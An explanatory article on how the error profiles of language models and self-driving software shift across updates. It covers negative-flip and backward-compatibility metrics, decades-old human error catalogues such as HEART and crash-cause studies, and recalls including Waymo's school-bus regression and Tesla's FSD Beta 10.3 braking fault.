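# How machine error profiles change across software updates and model versions

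## What is an error profile, and how can it change while the average score improves?

An error profile is the pattern of mistakes a system makes, including which ones occur, in which situations and how often. Human drivers, robotaxis and chatbots all have one. An error catalogue is a written record of an error profile. Designers of safeguards want a catalogue because nobody can check everything, and a check is useful only where mistakes occur. A clinic that knows its transcription software drops decimal points can have a pharmacist check only the doses.

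A catalogue of a system's mistakes helps only while the system keeps making them. People make much the same kinds of mistakes from one decade to the next, so a catalogue of human mistakes tends to stay current. But the developer of an automated driving system (software that drives without a human driver) or a language model (software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce answers) can replace it overnight. The new version may be better on average and still fail where the old one never did.

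Two systems can make the same number of mistakes but have quite different error profiles. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which tests how language models handle Saudi dialect and culture, therefore reports each type of error as a share of the model's total, separately from the raw count. The profile matters because users need a checklist if a model mostly leaves things out, but someone to check the facts if it mostly invents things.

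In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) sort language model errors into 17 categories, including computation errors, missing elements and unjustified refusals, and they plan to update the list as new models appear. Such categories are good for comparing models but too coarse to show everything an update does, since two versions can make the same number of computation errors on entirely different sums. Finding those differences requires comparing the versions case by case.

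### What an update can change

A release is a version of the software or model as its developer puts it into use, including its settings and instructions. The definition includes settings and instructions because an update can change any of these parts, and any such change can alter the error profile.

In a self-driving car the usual division is into four:

- Perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into objects, such as a cyclist or a parked van.
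- Prediction software estimates where the moving objects will go next.
- Planning software chooses the car's own path and speed.
- The map supplies what the developer already knows about the road, such as where its edges are.

A layer can also begin to fail without anyone changing it. For example, engineers might tune a car's planning software to a perception component that reports cyclists a little late. If an update makes the reports arrive earlier, the car may start braking too hard.

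Some real designs combine these layers. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a perception component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) presents a design in which a later component produces both the predictions about other road users and the car's driving actions. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, using "end-to-end" neural networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar. Merging layers matters for error profiles because engineers who retrain a merged network to see pedestrians better cannot assume that its steering is unchanged.

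A self-driving car's maps can be updated separately from its driving software. In a recall notice for 672 Waymo driving systems, NHTSA (2024), the US road safety regulator, gave separate cut-offs for driving software (released before May 29, 2024) and map software (released before June 4). The affected cars could fail to avoid a pole or similar object. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* lists a missing hard road edge on the map as one of the conditions for such a collision. The new driving software combined with the old map is therefore a different release from the two updates together, and may have a different error profile.

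A language model service has at least three layers. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are set by training and determine how the model responds. The serving computers run those weights for users. The harness is the software around the model, including its standing instructions, memory handling and default settings. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) means testing the model and its harness together.

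New weights usually come with an announcement and a new version number. Changes to the other two layers are easier to miss:

- **Serving computers.** On a 2025 incident page, *Model output quality*, Anthropic reported that a bug had degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's responses between August 5 and September 4. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) puts the whole episode down to three separate infrastructure faults.
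- **Harness.** In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding assistant to three changes, including a lower default for how much the model reasons and an instruction to keep answers short. The service that runs the model underneath was unaffected.

A model's name therefore does not reliably identify its release. The September 25 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at interpreting pictures. OpenAI fixed it, kept both names, and advised developers who work with images to rerun their evaluations, the fixed sets of tasks they use to score a model. The log also lists "chat-latest", a name that OpenAI moves to newer models as they come out, as it did on October 7 and November 24. In its programming reference, Microsoft tells developers to monitor a "fingerprint" in the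 model's replies for changes in the system that runs it.

### Counting what broke and what got fixed

A regression is something that worked in the old release and fails in the new one. The word comes from software testing and is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name, as *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) points out. A regression test is a stored case, often a past failure, that developers rerun on each new release.

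To count regressions, developers run both versions on the same cases and compare the results one by one. A case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that labels a photo collection. An update may reduce the total number of wrong labels, but each new mistake on an old photo still feels like a step backwards to the collection's owner.

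Take an invented example with 1,000 test cases. The old version gets 800 right and the new one 850.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 (negative flips) | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 110 (positive flips) | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The gain in score is the number of positive flips minus the number of negative flips, which is 110 − 60 = 50 cases, or five percentage points. Churn, the share of cases whose result changed in either direction, is (110 + 60) / 1,000, or 17%. So more than three times as many results changed as the gain in score suggests.

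The usual measure of regression is the negative flip rate. Unfortunately two quantities go by that name:

- negative flip rate over all cases = negative flips / all cases = 60 / 1,000 = 6%
- negative flip rate over old successes = negative flips / cases the old version got right = 60 / 800 = 7.5%

Yan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues divide the number of negative flips by all cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) and *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026), which compares search components, divide by the old successes instead. Dividing the all-cases rate by the old version's accuracy gives the rate over old successes (6% / 0.8 = 7.5%). The two rates differ more when the old version was less accurate. If it had got only 200 cases right, the same 60 negative flips would be 6% of all cases but 30% of the old successes. The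 all-cases rate suits someone who wants to know how often new failures will occur across all the work, while someone who relies on what the old version could do will care more about the rate over old successes.

Neither rate says how much of the new version's error profile is new. For that there is the negative flip impact, which Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, define as the negative flip rate over all cases divided by the new version's error rate:

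- negative flip impact = 6% / 15% = 60 / 150 = 40%

Suppose somebody had catalogued all 200 of the old version's errors. After the update, 110 of those errors (55%) no longer happen and 90 remain. The new version makes fewer errors overall, 150, but 60 of them (40%) are not in the catalogue. A safeguard designer who keeps using the catalogue will guard against 110 obsolete failures and leave the 60 new ones uncovered.

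Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, measure the same things by what the two versions have in common. Their "backward trust compatibility" is the share of old successes that survive the update, here 740 / 800 = 92.5%. Their "backward error compatibility" is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made, here 90 / 150 = 60%. They recommend reporting both, and an extreme case shows why. If a new version made only ten errors, all on cases the old version got right, trust compatibility would be 790 / 800, or nearly 99%. Error compatibility would be zero, and the old catalogue would contain none of the new version's errors.

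### Why the average score cannot settle the matter

The score fixes only the difference between positive and negative flips. It leaves their numbers open. All three of these updates take the system from 800 right answers to 850:

| Negative flips | Positive flips | Negative flip rate, all cases | Old catalogue entries still valid | New errors missing from the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 150 of 200 | 0 of 150 |
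| 60 | 110 | 6% | 90 of 200 | 60 of 150 |
| 150 | 200 | 15% | 0 of 200 | 150 of 150 |

If the update causes no negative flips, it has fixed 50 errors, and the old catalogue is still accurate apart from those 50 entries. If it causes 150, every old error is gone and every remaining error is new, so the catalogue is useless. Any number in between is also possible, and the two scores, 80% and 85%, don't show which of these updates took place. This is a problem because, as Sheng and Lu write, the field judges each new language model almost entirely by average accuracy.

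Yan and colleagues point out that a lower error rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a lower negative flip rate. An exact copy of the old version would have no negative flips even though its error rate is unchanged, and, as the table shows, the score can rise while the new version fails on dozens of cases the old one got right. The error rate does limit the number of negative flips, because every negative flip is an error of the new version. A version with 150 errors can have at most 150 negative flips, and only a version with no errors on the test is guaranteed to have none.

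Because of this ceiling, raw flip rates are hard to compare between a weak system and a strong one. Yan and colleagues adjust for it by dividing the negative flip rate by the product of the old version's accuracy and the new version's error rate. In the example, that product is 0.8 × 0.15 = 12%, or 120 cases, the number of negative flips expected if the new version's errors were independent of the old version's. The actual number is 60, half of that, so the two versions share more errors than chance would produce. The old catalogue therefore still carries some information about the new version, though a good deal less than its owner might suppose.

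### Flips that are noise, and flips that matter more than others

The update does not cause every flip. Language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, and Anthropic warns in its guide to evaluations that an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose both versions solve each of 1,000 tasks in 90% of attempts. If testers run each version once per task, the chance that the old one passes and the new one fails is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, so they would record about 90 negative flips even if the system had not changed.

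One remedy is to run each case many times and compare success rates. Sheng and Lu instead set the models to always pick the most probable next piece of text, so that each version gives one fixed answer per case and the flips are reproducible. However, that answer may not represent what users see when the service runs with some randomness.

The formulas also weight all flips equally, although some do more harm than others in practice. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a finance department that runs receipts through text-recognition software and then checks the company names against a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle llc." with two zeros. The list works only because the software reads the zeros as zeros. An update trained on more varied handwriting might raise overall accuracy but cause the software to read those zeros as the letter O. The name would then come out as "Google llc.", which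 is not on the list, and the department would start paying forged receipts that it used to catch.

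## Does a catalogue of human error stay valid for decades?

A catalogue of human error stays largely valid for decades in the kinds of mistakes it lists, but much less so in the numbers it gives for them. The evidence comes from risk analysts in hazardous industries, who have used published tables of human error since the early 1980s, and from American crash investigators, who sorted drivers' mistakes into similar categories in the 1970s and again in the 2000s.

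An analyst who estimates the risk of a reactor accident needs to know how often an operator will skip a step or misread a dial. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) was an early method for estimating these error rates. Alan Swain and colleagues spent the 1960s collecting data on human performance, mainly for the assembly of nuclear weapons. In 1983 Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the method for power plants in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up an error probability for each in THERP's tables, and combines the probabilities.

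Jerry Williams's Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), from 1985, is quicker to use. Each of nine general types of task has a basic probability of failure, which the analyst then raises for any of 38 "error-producing conditions" that apply. Every condition has a multiplier, the most by which it can raise the probability. According to Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, the multiplier is about 17 for unfamiliarity with the task, 11 for time pressure and 1.4 for boredom. Since a condition rarely applies in full, the analyst also judges how much of it is present, on a scale from 0 to 1:

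- error probability = basic probability × [(multiplier − 1) × share present + 1], with one such bracket for each condition

A routine task might have a basic failure probability of 2% and be done under mild time pressure (share 0.2). The multiplier is then (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3, which raises the estimate to 6%.

### Checking HEART against thirty years of research

The multipliers came from research available in the early 1980s. Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 later papers, abstracts and internet sources to see whether the multipliers still held. They accepted only studies with at least ten participants per condition, people representative of the working population, and usable counts of errors. These criteria excluded studies that measured only reaction times and left 180 papers.

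They kept 32 of the 38 conditions with their original multipliers, and changed the multipliers of the other six:

| Condition | Old multiplier | New multiplier | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays or procedures with inconsistent meanings | 1.2 | 3 | Few studies; one found 2.2 times as many errors |
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 | Few studies, with results from 1.02 to 2.2 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 | Factors of 1.4 and 1.9 in an experiment on cold |
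| More people than the task needs, per extra person | 1.03 | 1.2 | One study, of driving tests: 1.29 |
| Age, per ten years between 25 and 85 | 1.02 | 1.16 | About 15 papers |
| Lost sleep, per 24 hours | 1.1 | 1.2 | Many studies |

Bell and Williams describe these as minor adjustments, which is fair for the method as a whole, but they can change a particular estimate substantially. If the operator in the example also has to work with somewhat inconsistent displays (share 0.5), the estimate is 6.6% with the old multiplier and 12% with the new one. The age correction looks small in the table, but it compounds. From age 25 to 65, the old figure gives about 8% more errors and the new one about 81%.

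Bell and Williams kept 32 multipliers, either because new studies supported them or because they found nothing to contradict them. For some conditions, there were no relevant studies to find. Nobody had systematically studied how conflicts between short-term and long-term goals affect error rates, for instance, so that multiplier was kept without new evidence. Williams was also checking his own method, and his company paid for part of the work. Because the search started from the conditions already on the list, it was better suited to correcting the list than to finding missing conditions.

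Even so, they added two conditions: distraction, with a multiplier of up to 4, and time of day, with a multiplier of 2.4 between the best hour (about 16:00) and the worst (about 03:00). Both already affected people in 1985, but researchers had since measured the effect of time of day. Most of the corrections to HEART probably reflect better estimates rather than changes in the operators.

### Crash causes thirty years apart

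For driving, *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1977) is the older source. Technicians went to the scene of 2,258 accidents in Monroe County, Indiana, and a team of specialists examined 420 of them in depth. The newer *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (NHTSA, 2008) covers a nationally representative sample of 5,471 crashes from July 2005 to December 2007.

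Both divide drivers' errors into four groups. In a recognition error, the driver fails to notice or understand something, such as a car coming from the side. Decision errors include driving too fast and wrongly assuming that another car will stop. In a performance error, the driver makes a sound decision but carries it out badly, such as by overcorrecting after a skid. In a non-performance error, the driver has fallen asleep or blacked out.

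| Error group | Indiana, definite causes | Indiana, definite or probable causes | US survey, 2005–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41.4% | 56.0% | 40.6% |
| Decision | 28.6% | 52.1% | 34.1% |
| Performance | 6.9% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| Non-performance | 1.7% | 2.1% | 7.1% |

The Indiana figures are percentages of all accidents in the in-depth sample, while the survey figures are percentages of the crashes that investigators attributed to a driver. Another 7.9% of the crashes attributed to a driver involved other or unknown driver errors.

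The columns measure different things, and the near match between 41.4% and 40.6% is a coincidence. Treat and colleagues counted a factor as a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. One accident could have several causes, so the "definite or probable" column adds up to more than 100%. NHTSA's investigators normally picked one "critical reason" per crash, usually the last thing to go wrong, and the agency warns readers not to treat it as the cause.

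In one of the survey's cases, a 63-year-old woman drove past a stop sign that overgrown branches had completely covered, and hit another car. She was on an unfamiliar route and thinking about an appointment. The investigators gave the hidden sign as the critical reason and recorded her inattention only as an associated factor. The Indiana team could have named both as causes.

The same caution applies to the best-known figures from the two studies. Treat and colleagues found human factors to be at least a probable cause of 92.6% of accidents, and NHTSA, in a 2015 summary of the later survey, assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94% of crashes. The two percentages measure different things, so their similarity does not show that nothing had changed in thirty years.

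The ranking is a better guide. In both studies, recognition errors come first, followed by decision errors, performance errors and non-performances. Of the assignments to these four groups, recognition errors make up 46% in Indiana (using the broader column) and 44% in the survey, and decision errors make up 43% and 37%. The most common single error in both studies is that the driver did not look, or looked and did not see. Treat and colleagues called this "improper lookout" (23.1% of accidents), and NHTSA called it "inadequate surveillance" (20.3% of driver-attributed crashes).

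The largest relative change is in non-performances, which rose from 2.1% to 7.1%. The rise may reflect which crashes were studied rather than more drivers falling asleep. The survey included only crashes serious enough for an ambulance call and a tow truck, whereas roughly three-quarters of the Indiana accidents damaged only property.

Some of the agreement may also come from how the studies classified errors. Both sets of categories go back in part to work at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory around 1970, and investigators who use similar forms tend to report similar kinds of error. Treat and colleagues also required inattention to be counted as a recognition error, even when a bad decision seemed to have caused it. The studies therefore show that the old categories still fitted most crashes in 2007, but they are weaker evidence that no new category was needed.

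### What new equipment changes

NHTSA called the information in the Indiana catalogue "seriously outdated" because vehicles had changed and drivers now had dashboard electronics for entertainment, navigation and communication.

Some of the old entries do describe equipment more than people. Treat and colleagues found that in 4.8% of the Indiana accidents, the driver braked so hard that the front wheels locked, and the car went straight on when the driver tried to steer out of trouble. Drivers presumably still brake as hard, but antilock brakes, now standard on new cars, keep the wheels turning so that steering still works.

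Distraction has changed in the other direction. The distractions inside the car that Treat and colleagues list are conversations with passengers (3.6% of accidents), events such as a dropped cigarette (1.7%), and radios and tape players (1.4%). By 2005–07, drivers were also using phones. NHTSA found that 11.6% of drivers in the crashes it studied had been talking, either to a passenger or on a phone, and that 0.2% had been dialling or hanging up. NHTSA counted these activities whether or not they contributed to the crash, so its figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Its survey also ended in December 2007, six months after the first iPhone went on sale, so it provides almost no information about drivers who read messages or watch videos.

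Control rooms have changed too. THERP's table of errors in checking displays has seven entries for analogue meters and only one for digital indicators. That was reasonable for a power plant in 1983, but an analyst who applies the table to a control room full of screens is using it well beyond its original purpose. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since compiled a new set of human error data as part of an effort to modernise its methods.

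Automation adds mode confusion, an error that could hardly exist without it. A driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes under a human driver's supervision, may be controlling both steering and speed, only speed, or neither. A driver who believes the car is still steering after it has handed the steering back will act correctly for the mode they think it is in, and the car will drift out of its lane. An update that changes when the system hands back control can cause the same confusion in a driver who understood the old version well.

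The underlying slip is older than automation. Treat and colleagues give the example of a driver used to an automatic gearbox who forgets to press the clutch in a manual car and runs into the vehicle ahead. A psychologist could classify both drivers as acting on a habit that does not suit the machine. But a designer of safeguards needs to know where the habit will cause trouble, and a list from 1977 could not have included a steering system that switches itself off.

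### Kinds, conditions and rates

Some parts of a catalogue of human error therefore stay valid longer than others. The broad kinds of error have lasted best, followed by the conditions that make errors more likely. Bell and Williams kept all 38 of these conditions, although they more than doubled one multiplier. Error rates are the least stable because they vary with the equipment, the task and how often people do it. Neither crash study gives an error rate, since a share of crashes doesn't tell us how many mistakes drivers make per mile. All the percentages in the table above could stay the same even if every kind of error became half as common.

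The kinds of human error last because every operator has the same limited perception, memory and attention, and these do not change noticeably within a few generations. Aerossurance's *James Reason's 12 Principles of Error Management* summarises the psychologist's views, including that "success and failure spring from the same psychological roots". An experienced driver can change gear while thinking about something else because the movements have become automatic, and for the same reason may put a foot where the clutch used to be. Training can't remove the slip entirely without removing the skill. Reason advised changing the conditions under which people work instead of trying to change the human condition, and HEART's list of conditions is meant to help in the same way.

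People have the same weaknesses, but they don't all fail at the same moment. The woman who missed the stop sign behind the branches normally drove home another way, and a regular on that road might have stopped from memory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 drivers each have a 1% chance of missing a partly hidden sign. If they err independently, about ten will drive through, and the chance that all 1,000 will is practically zero.

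Now suppose that 1,000 robotaxis have the same driving software and the same map. They may also miss 1% of 100 partly hidden signs, but they could do this by recognising 99 signs every time and missing the same one every time. All 1,000 cars would then drive through the same junction. Hundreds of cars shared one fault in the 2024 Waymo recall over collisions with poles.

Human drivers share some weaknesses too. A badly designed junction misleads many of them in the same way, and everybody is worse at three in the morning. But even for the worst hour, HEART multiplies the chance of an error by only 2.4, so most people still get most things right. The human population also changes slowly, as drivers learn, age and buy new cars, and an entry such as "drivers sometimes miss partly hidden signs" will still be roughly true next year and in the next town. A similar entry for the robotaxis has to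 specify which signs and which software release.

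## What have updates to automated driving software broken, and what have they failed to fix?

Updates have made robotaxis drive past stopped school buses and made Teslas brake for hazards that weren't there. They have also failed to remove older errors, such as driving into closed freeway lanes. Most of the public evidence comes from recall reports. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in vehicles on American roads has to report it to NHTSA, with the number of vehicles, the history of the problem and the remedy. When the defect is in software, the manufacturer sends the car a new version remotely, sometimes weeks before it files the report.

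### The school bus regression

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers must stop, usually in both directions, and wait until the arm goes back in. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove on while the arm was still out.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this behaviour to two parts of the software that worked badly together. An older feature kept the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to Waymo, the feature had not caused this behaviour in earlier releases. The release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus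 or another priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the robotaxi out of the way by driving past the bus.

The older feature worked as its designers intended, but it began to cause errors because another layer gave it different information, as in the earlier cyclist example. An engineer reviewing the feature's past errors would have found no warning about school buses.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
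| August 20, 2025 | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| September 22 | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on too early |
| September 25 to November 14 | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations that the company links to the fault |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the fault while investigating a rise in school bus passes |
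| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee decides on a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the hotfix on all affected vehicles |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo reported no collisions from the fault. Its monitoring detected the event of September 22, but the company only later recognised it as the earliest known case. NHTSA learned of the problem from the media and opened an investigation on October 17. The agency's opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes a robotaxi in Atlanta that stopped at a side street, steered around the front of a bus and drove down its other side while students were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA thought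 similar incidents had probably happened before.

The hotfix reversed the priorities, so that staying stopped for a school bus came before clearing the way. It also included other improvements around school buses. Waymo does not mention a return to the old prediction method, so the fleet probably got a new combination of software rather than a rollback to the previous release.

### School bus passes after the hotfix

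Waymo told NHTSA that it believed the hotfix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. In a November 20 letter to the company, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), its lawyers had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that updates were in place. In one of those five, a robotaxi drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

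Those five passes are weaker evidence against the hotfix than they seem, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17 and some of the cars may have been running the old software.

Later passes are harder to explain this way. In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*), and by mid-January 2026 the count was 24. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another pass on March 25.

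At least one of these later passes had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed a January 12 incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to one of Waymo's remote assistants, who advise the cars in unclear situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus. Five human-driven vehicles also passed it.

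The car's software had stopped for the bus and then followed the assistant's bad advice. Reordering the software's priorities would not have corrected that advice. But the result for the children at the bus stop was the same as in September, and a catalogue that described only outcomes would list both events under "passes stopped school buses".

The August release may not explain all the earlier passes either. Education Week (2026) reported that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025, three months before the release. Austin's count starts in the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but Waymo did not deploy the release broadly until mid-September. These starting dates don't prove that a car passed a bus before the new software arrived. If one did, that pass had another cause,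 which the hotfix may not have fixed.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that NHTSA noted most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo completed the hotfix. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

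"Most" is hard to interpret without the dates and the total. The faulty release was in broad use for only about nine weeks before the hotfix was complete, and NHTSA could count later incidents over a much longer period. In a hypothetical case with 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 20 in the next 40 weeks, two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the hotfix, even though the weekly rate had fallen from 1.1 to 0.5.

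Austin's figures suggest a fall of this kind. The district counted 19 passes in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year and five in the next eight, which included the Christmas holidays. The hotfix probably removed many of the passes that the August release had caused, but the cars still passed some school buses.

An assistant chief of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket will probably make one driver more careful around every school bus from then on, while a software update changes every car in the fleet at once but may correct only the cause that the engineers found.

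### A release that lasted one night

Release 10.3 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, from October 2021, is an older example of a regression. FSD Beta was a driver-assistance system, despite its name. Before the release went out, Tesla's own testers found one regression, a problem with some left turns at traffic lights. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, reported the problem on Twitter and said a fix was on the way.

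Tesla sent a software update to its beta users late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, and the next morning customers began reporting false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking, according to the chronology in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*.

According to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*, the fault appeared in cars that had just woken from Sentry Mode, in which a parked car monitors its surroundings, or Summon Standby, in which it is ready to move on the owner's command. Both modes put one of the car's chips into a low-power state. When the car woke up, communication between two chips could fail, which made the software's speed estimates inconsistent. The software could then register another vehicle as having a negative velocity, as if it were moving backwards, and warn the driver or brake to avoid a collision. The same car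 might therefore brake for no reason after some stops but not others.

Tesla reacted within hours. Claims Journal lists the steps:

- The company cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it.
- It switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking in the affected cars.
- Musk announced a temporary return to version 10.2.
- On October 25, Tesla began to install a corrected version, 10.3.1, and switched the two safety features back on.

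By October 29, all but 17 of the 11,704 recalled cars had an update. (Justia's recall listing, *TESLA MODEL Y 2021*, puts the number of recalled cars at 11,728.) Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

Switching off emergency braking was a sensible emergency measure, but it changed the cars' error profile again. They could no longer brake automatically for any hazard, real or imaginary. A driver who had relied on the feature on Friday no longer had it in the same car on Sunday evening.

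Tesla noticed its regression overnight, while Waymo needed weeks. One likely reason is that every Tesla had a driver who would feel sudden braking and could complain. A robotaxi passenger might not notice that the car had pulled away from a school bus too early, and many robotaxis drive with nobody inside.

### A behaviour that Tesla added on purpose

Tesla also recalled cars running FSD Beta over software that worked as its developers intended. Some versions let the car roll slowly through an all-way stop, where traffic law requires drivers from every direction to stop completely. Firmware release 2020.40.4.10, of October 20, 2020, introduced these "rolling stops", according to the recall report on file at NHTSA and Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*.

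The company had set conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to enable it in the settings, and the car had to be moving below 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. Visibility had to be good enough, and no road into the junction could have a speed limit above 30 mph.

Tesla discussed the feature with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on January 20 to disable it, beginning with release 2021.44.30.15. The feature had been in use for fifteen months, while the fault in version 10.3 lasted about two days.

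More testing for malfunctions would not have removed rolling stops. A car that rolled through an empty junction at 5 mph would have passed a test based on Tesla's specification but failed one based on traffic law. The behaviour may not have been a regression, because FSD Beta itself was first released in October 2020 and there may have been no earlier version that stopped properly. Anyone compiling an error catalogue should ask whose rules define an error, because a developer's list of known faults will omit mistakes that the developer considers features.

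### Closed freeway lanes

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones on freeways. One did so in Phoenix on April 11 and five more did on April 19, all driving past signs marking the ramp as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of planned closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, in June, filed a recall for 3,871 vehicles. Such clusters are expected when every car runs the same software.

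Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars may have entered construction zones because the software failed to recognise them or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo's first filing, on June 17, described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operating procedures. In the amended version of July 2, Waymo reported that it had updated all its driverless vehicles between June 16 and June 29. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff help more when a car entered one anyway.

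Waymo's robotaxis continued to enter closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The next day, a robotaxi tried to overtake police cars that were holding back freeway traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide.

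On November 19, Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. In the statement quoted by Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it attributed the events to "unusual circumstances" and did not mention a particular release.

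It is tempting to conclude that the June update failed, and it clearly did not solve the whole problem. But three different histories could lead to the same eleven incidents:

- The update may have corrected how the software handles ramp signs and rows of cones, and left it unable to handle other kinds of closure.
- A later release may have undone part of the correction, which would make some of the autumn incidents regressions.
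- The update may have made each encounter safer while the cars met more closures.

The number of incidents can't settle the question. The June report describes 13 entries between April 11 and May 18, and there were 11 in a period of similar length in the autumn. But the June report also mentions "other events" without counting them, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Neither count comes with the number of closures the cars drove past correctly. A safeguard designer can keep "drives into closed freeway lanes" in the catalogue, but which closures are dangerous may have changed completely between May and October.

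### Floods and police officers

Waymo dealt with floods by avoiding them. On April 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes the defect in general terms as slowing for such water without stopping.

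On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and tightened its weather restrictions to make its cars less likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on May 6. NHTSA acknowledged the recall and told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the remedy.

These restrictions reduced how often the error could occur, but a car that met deep water anyway might still have driven in. Fewer encounters reduce the risk to passengers just as better driving would, but they are much less reassuring to anyone who plans to extend the service to a rainier city.

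Waymo's other November 19 recall concerns how its cars respond to police officers and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. The car seems to have treated the signal as over once it could no longer see the officer, whereas most human drivers would remember that they had been told to wait. Waymo completed an update for this on November 6, before it filed the recall.

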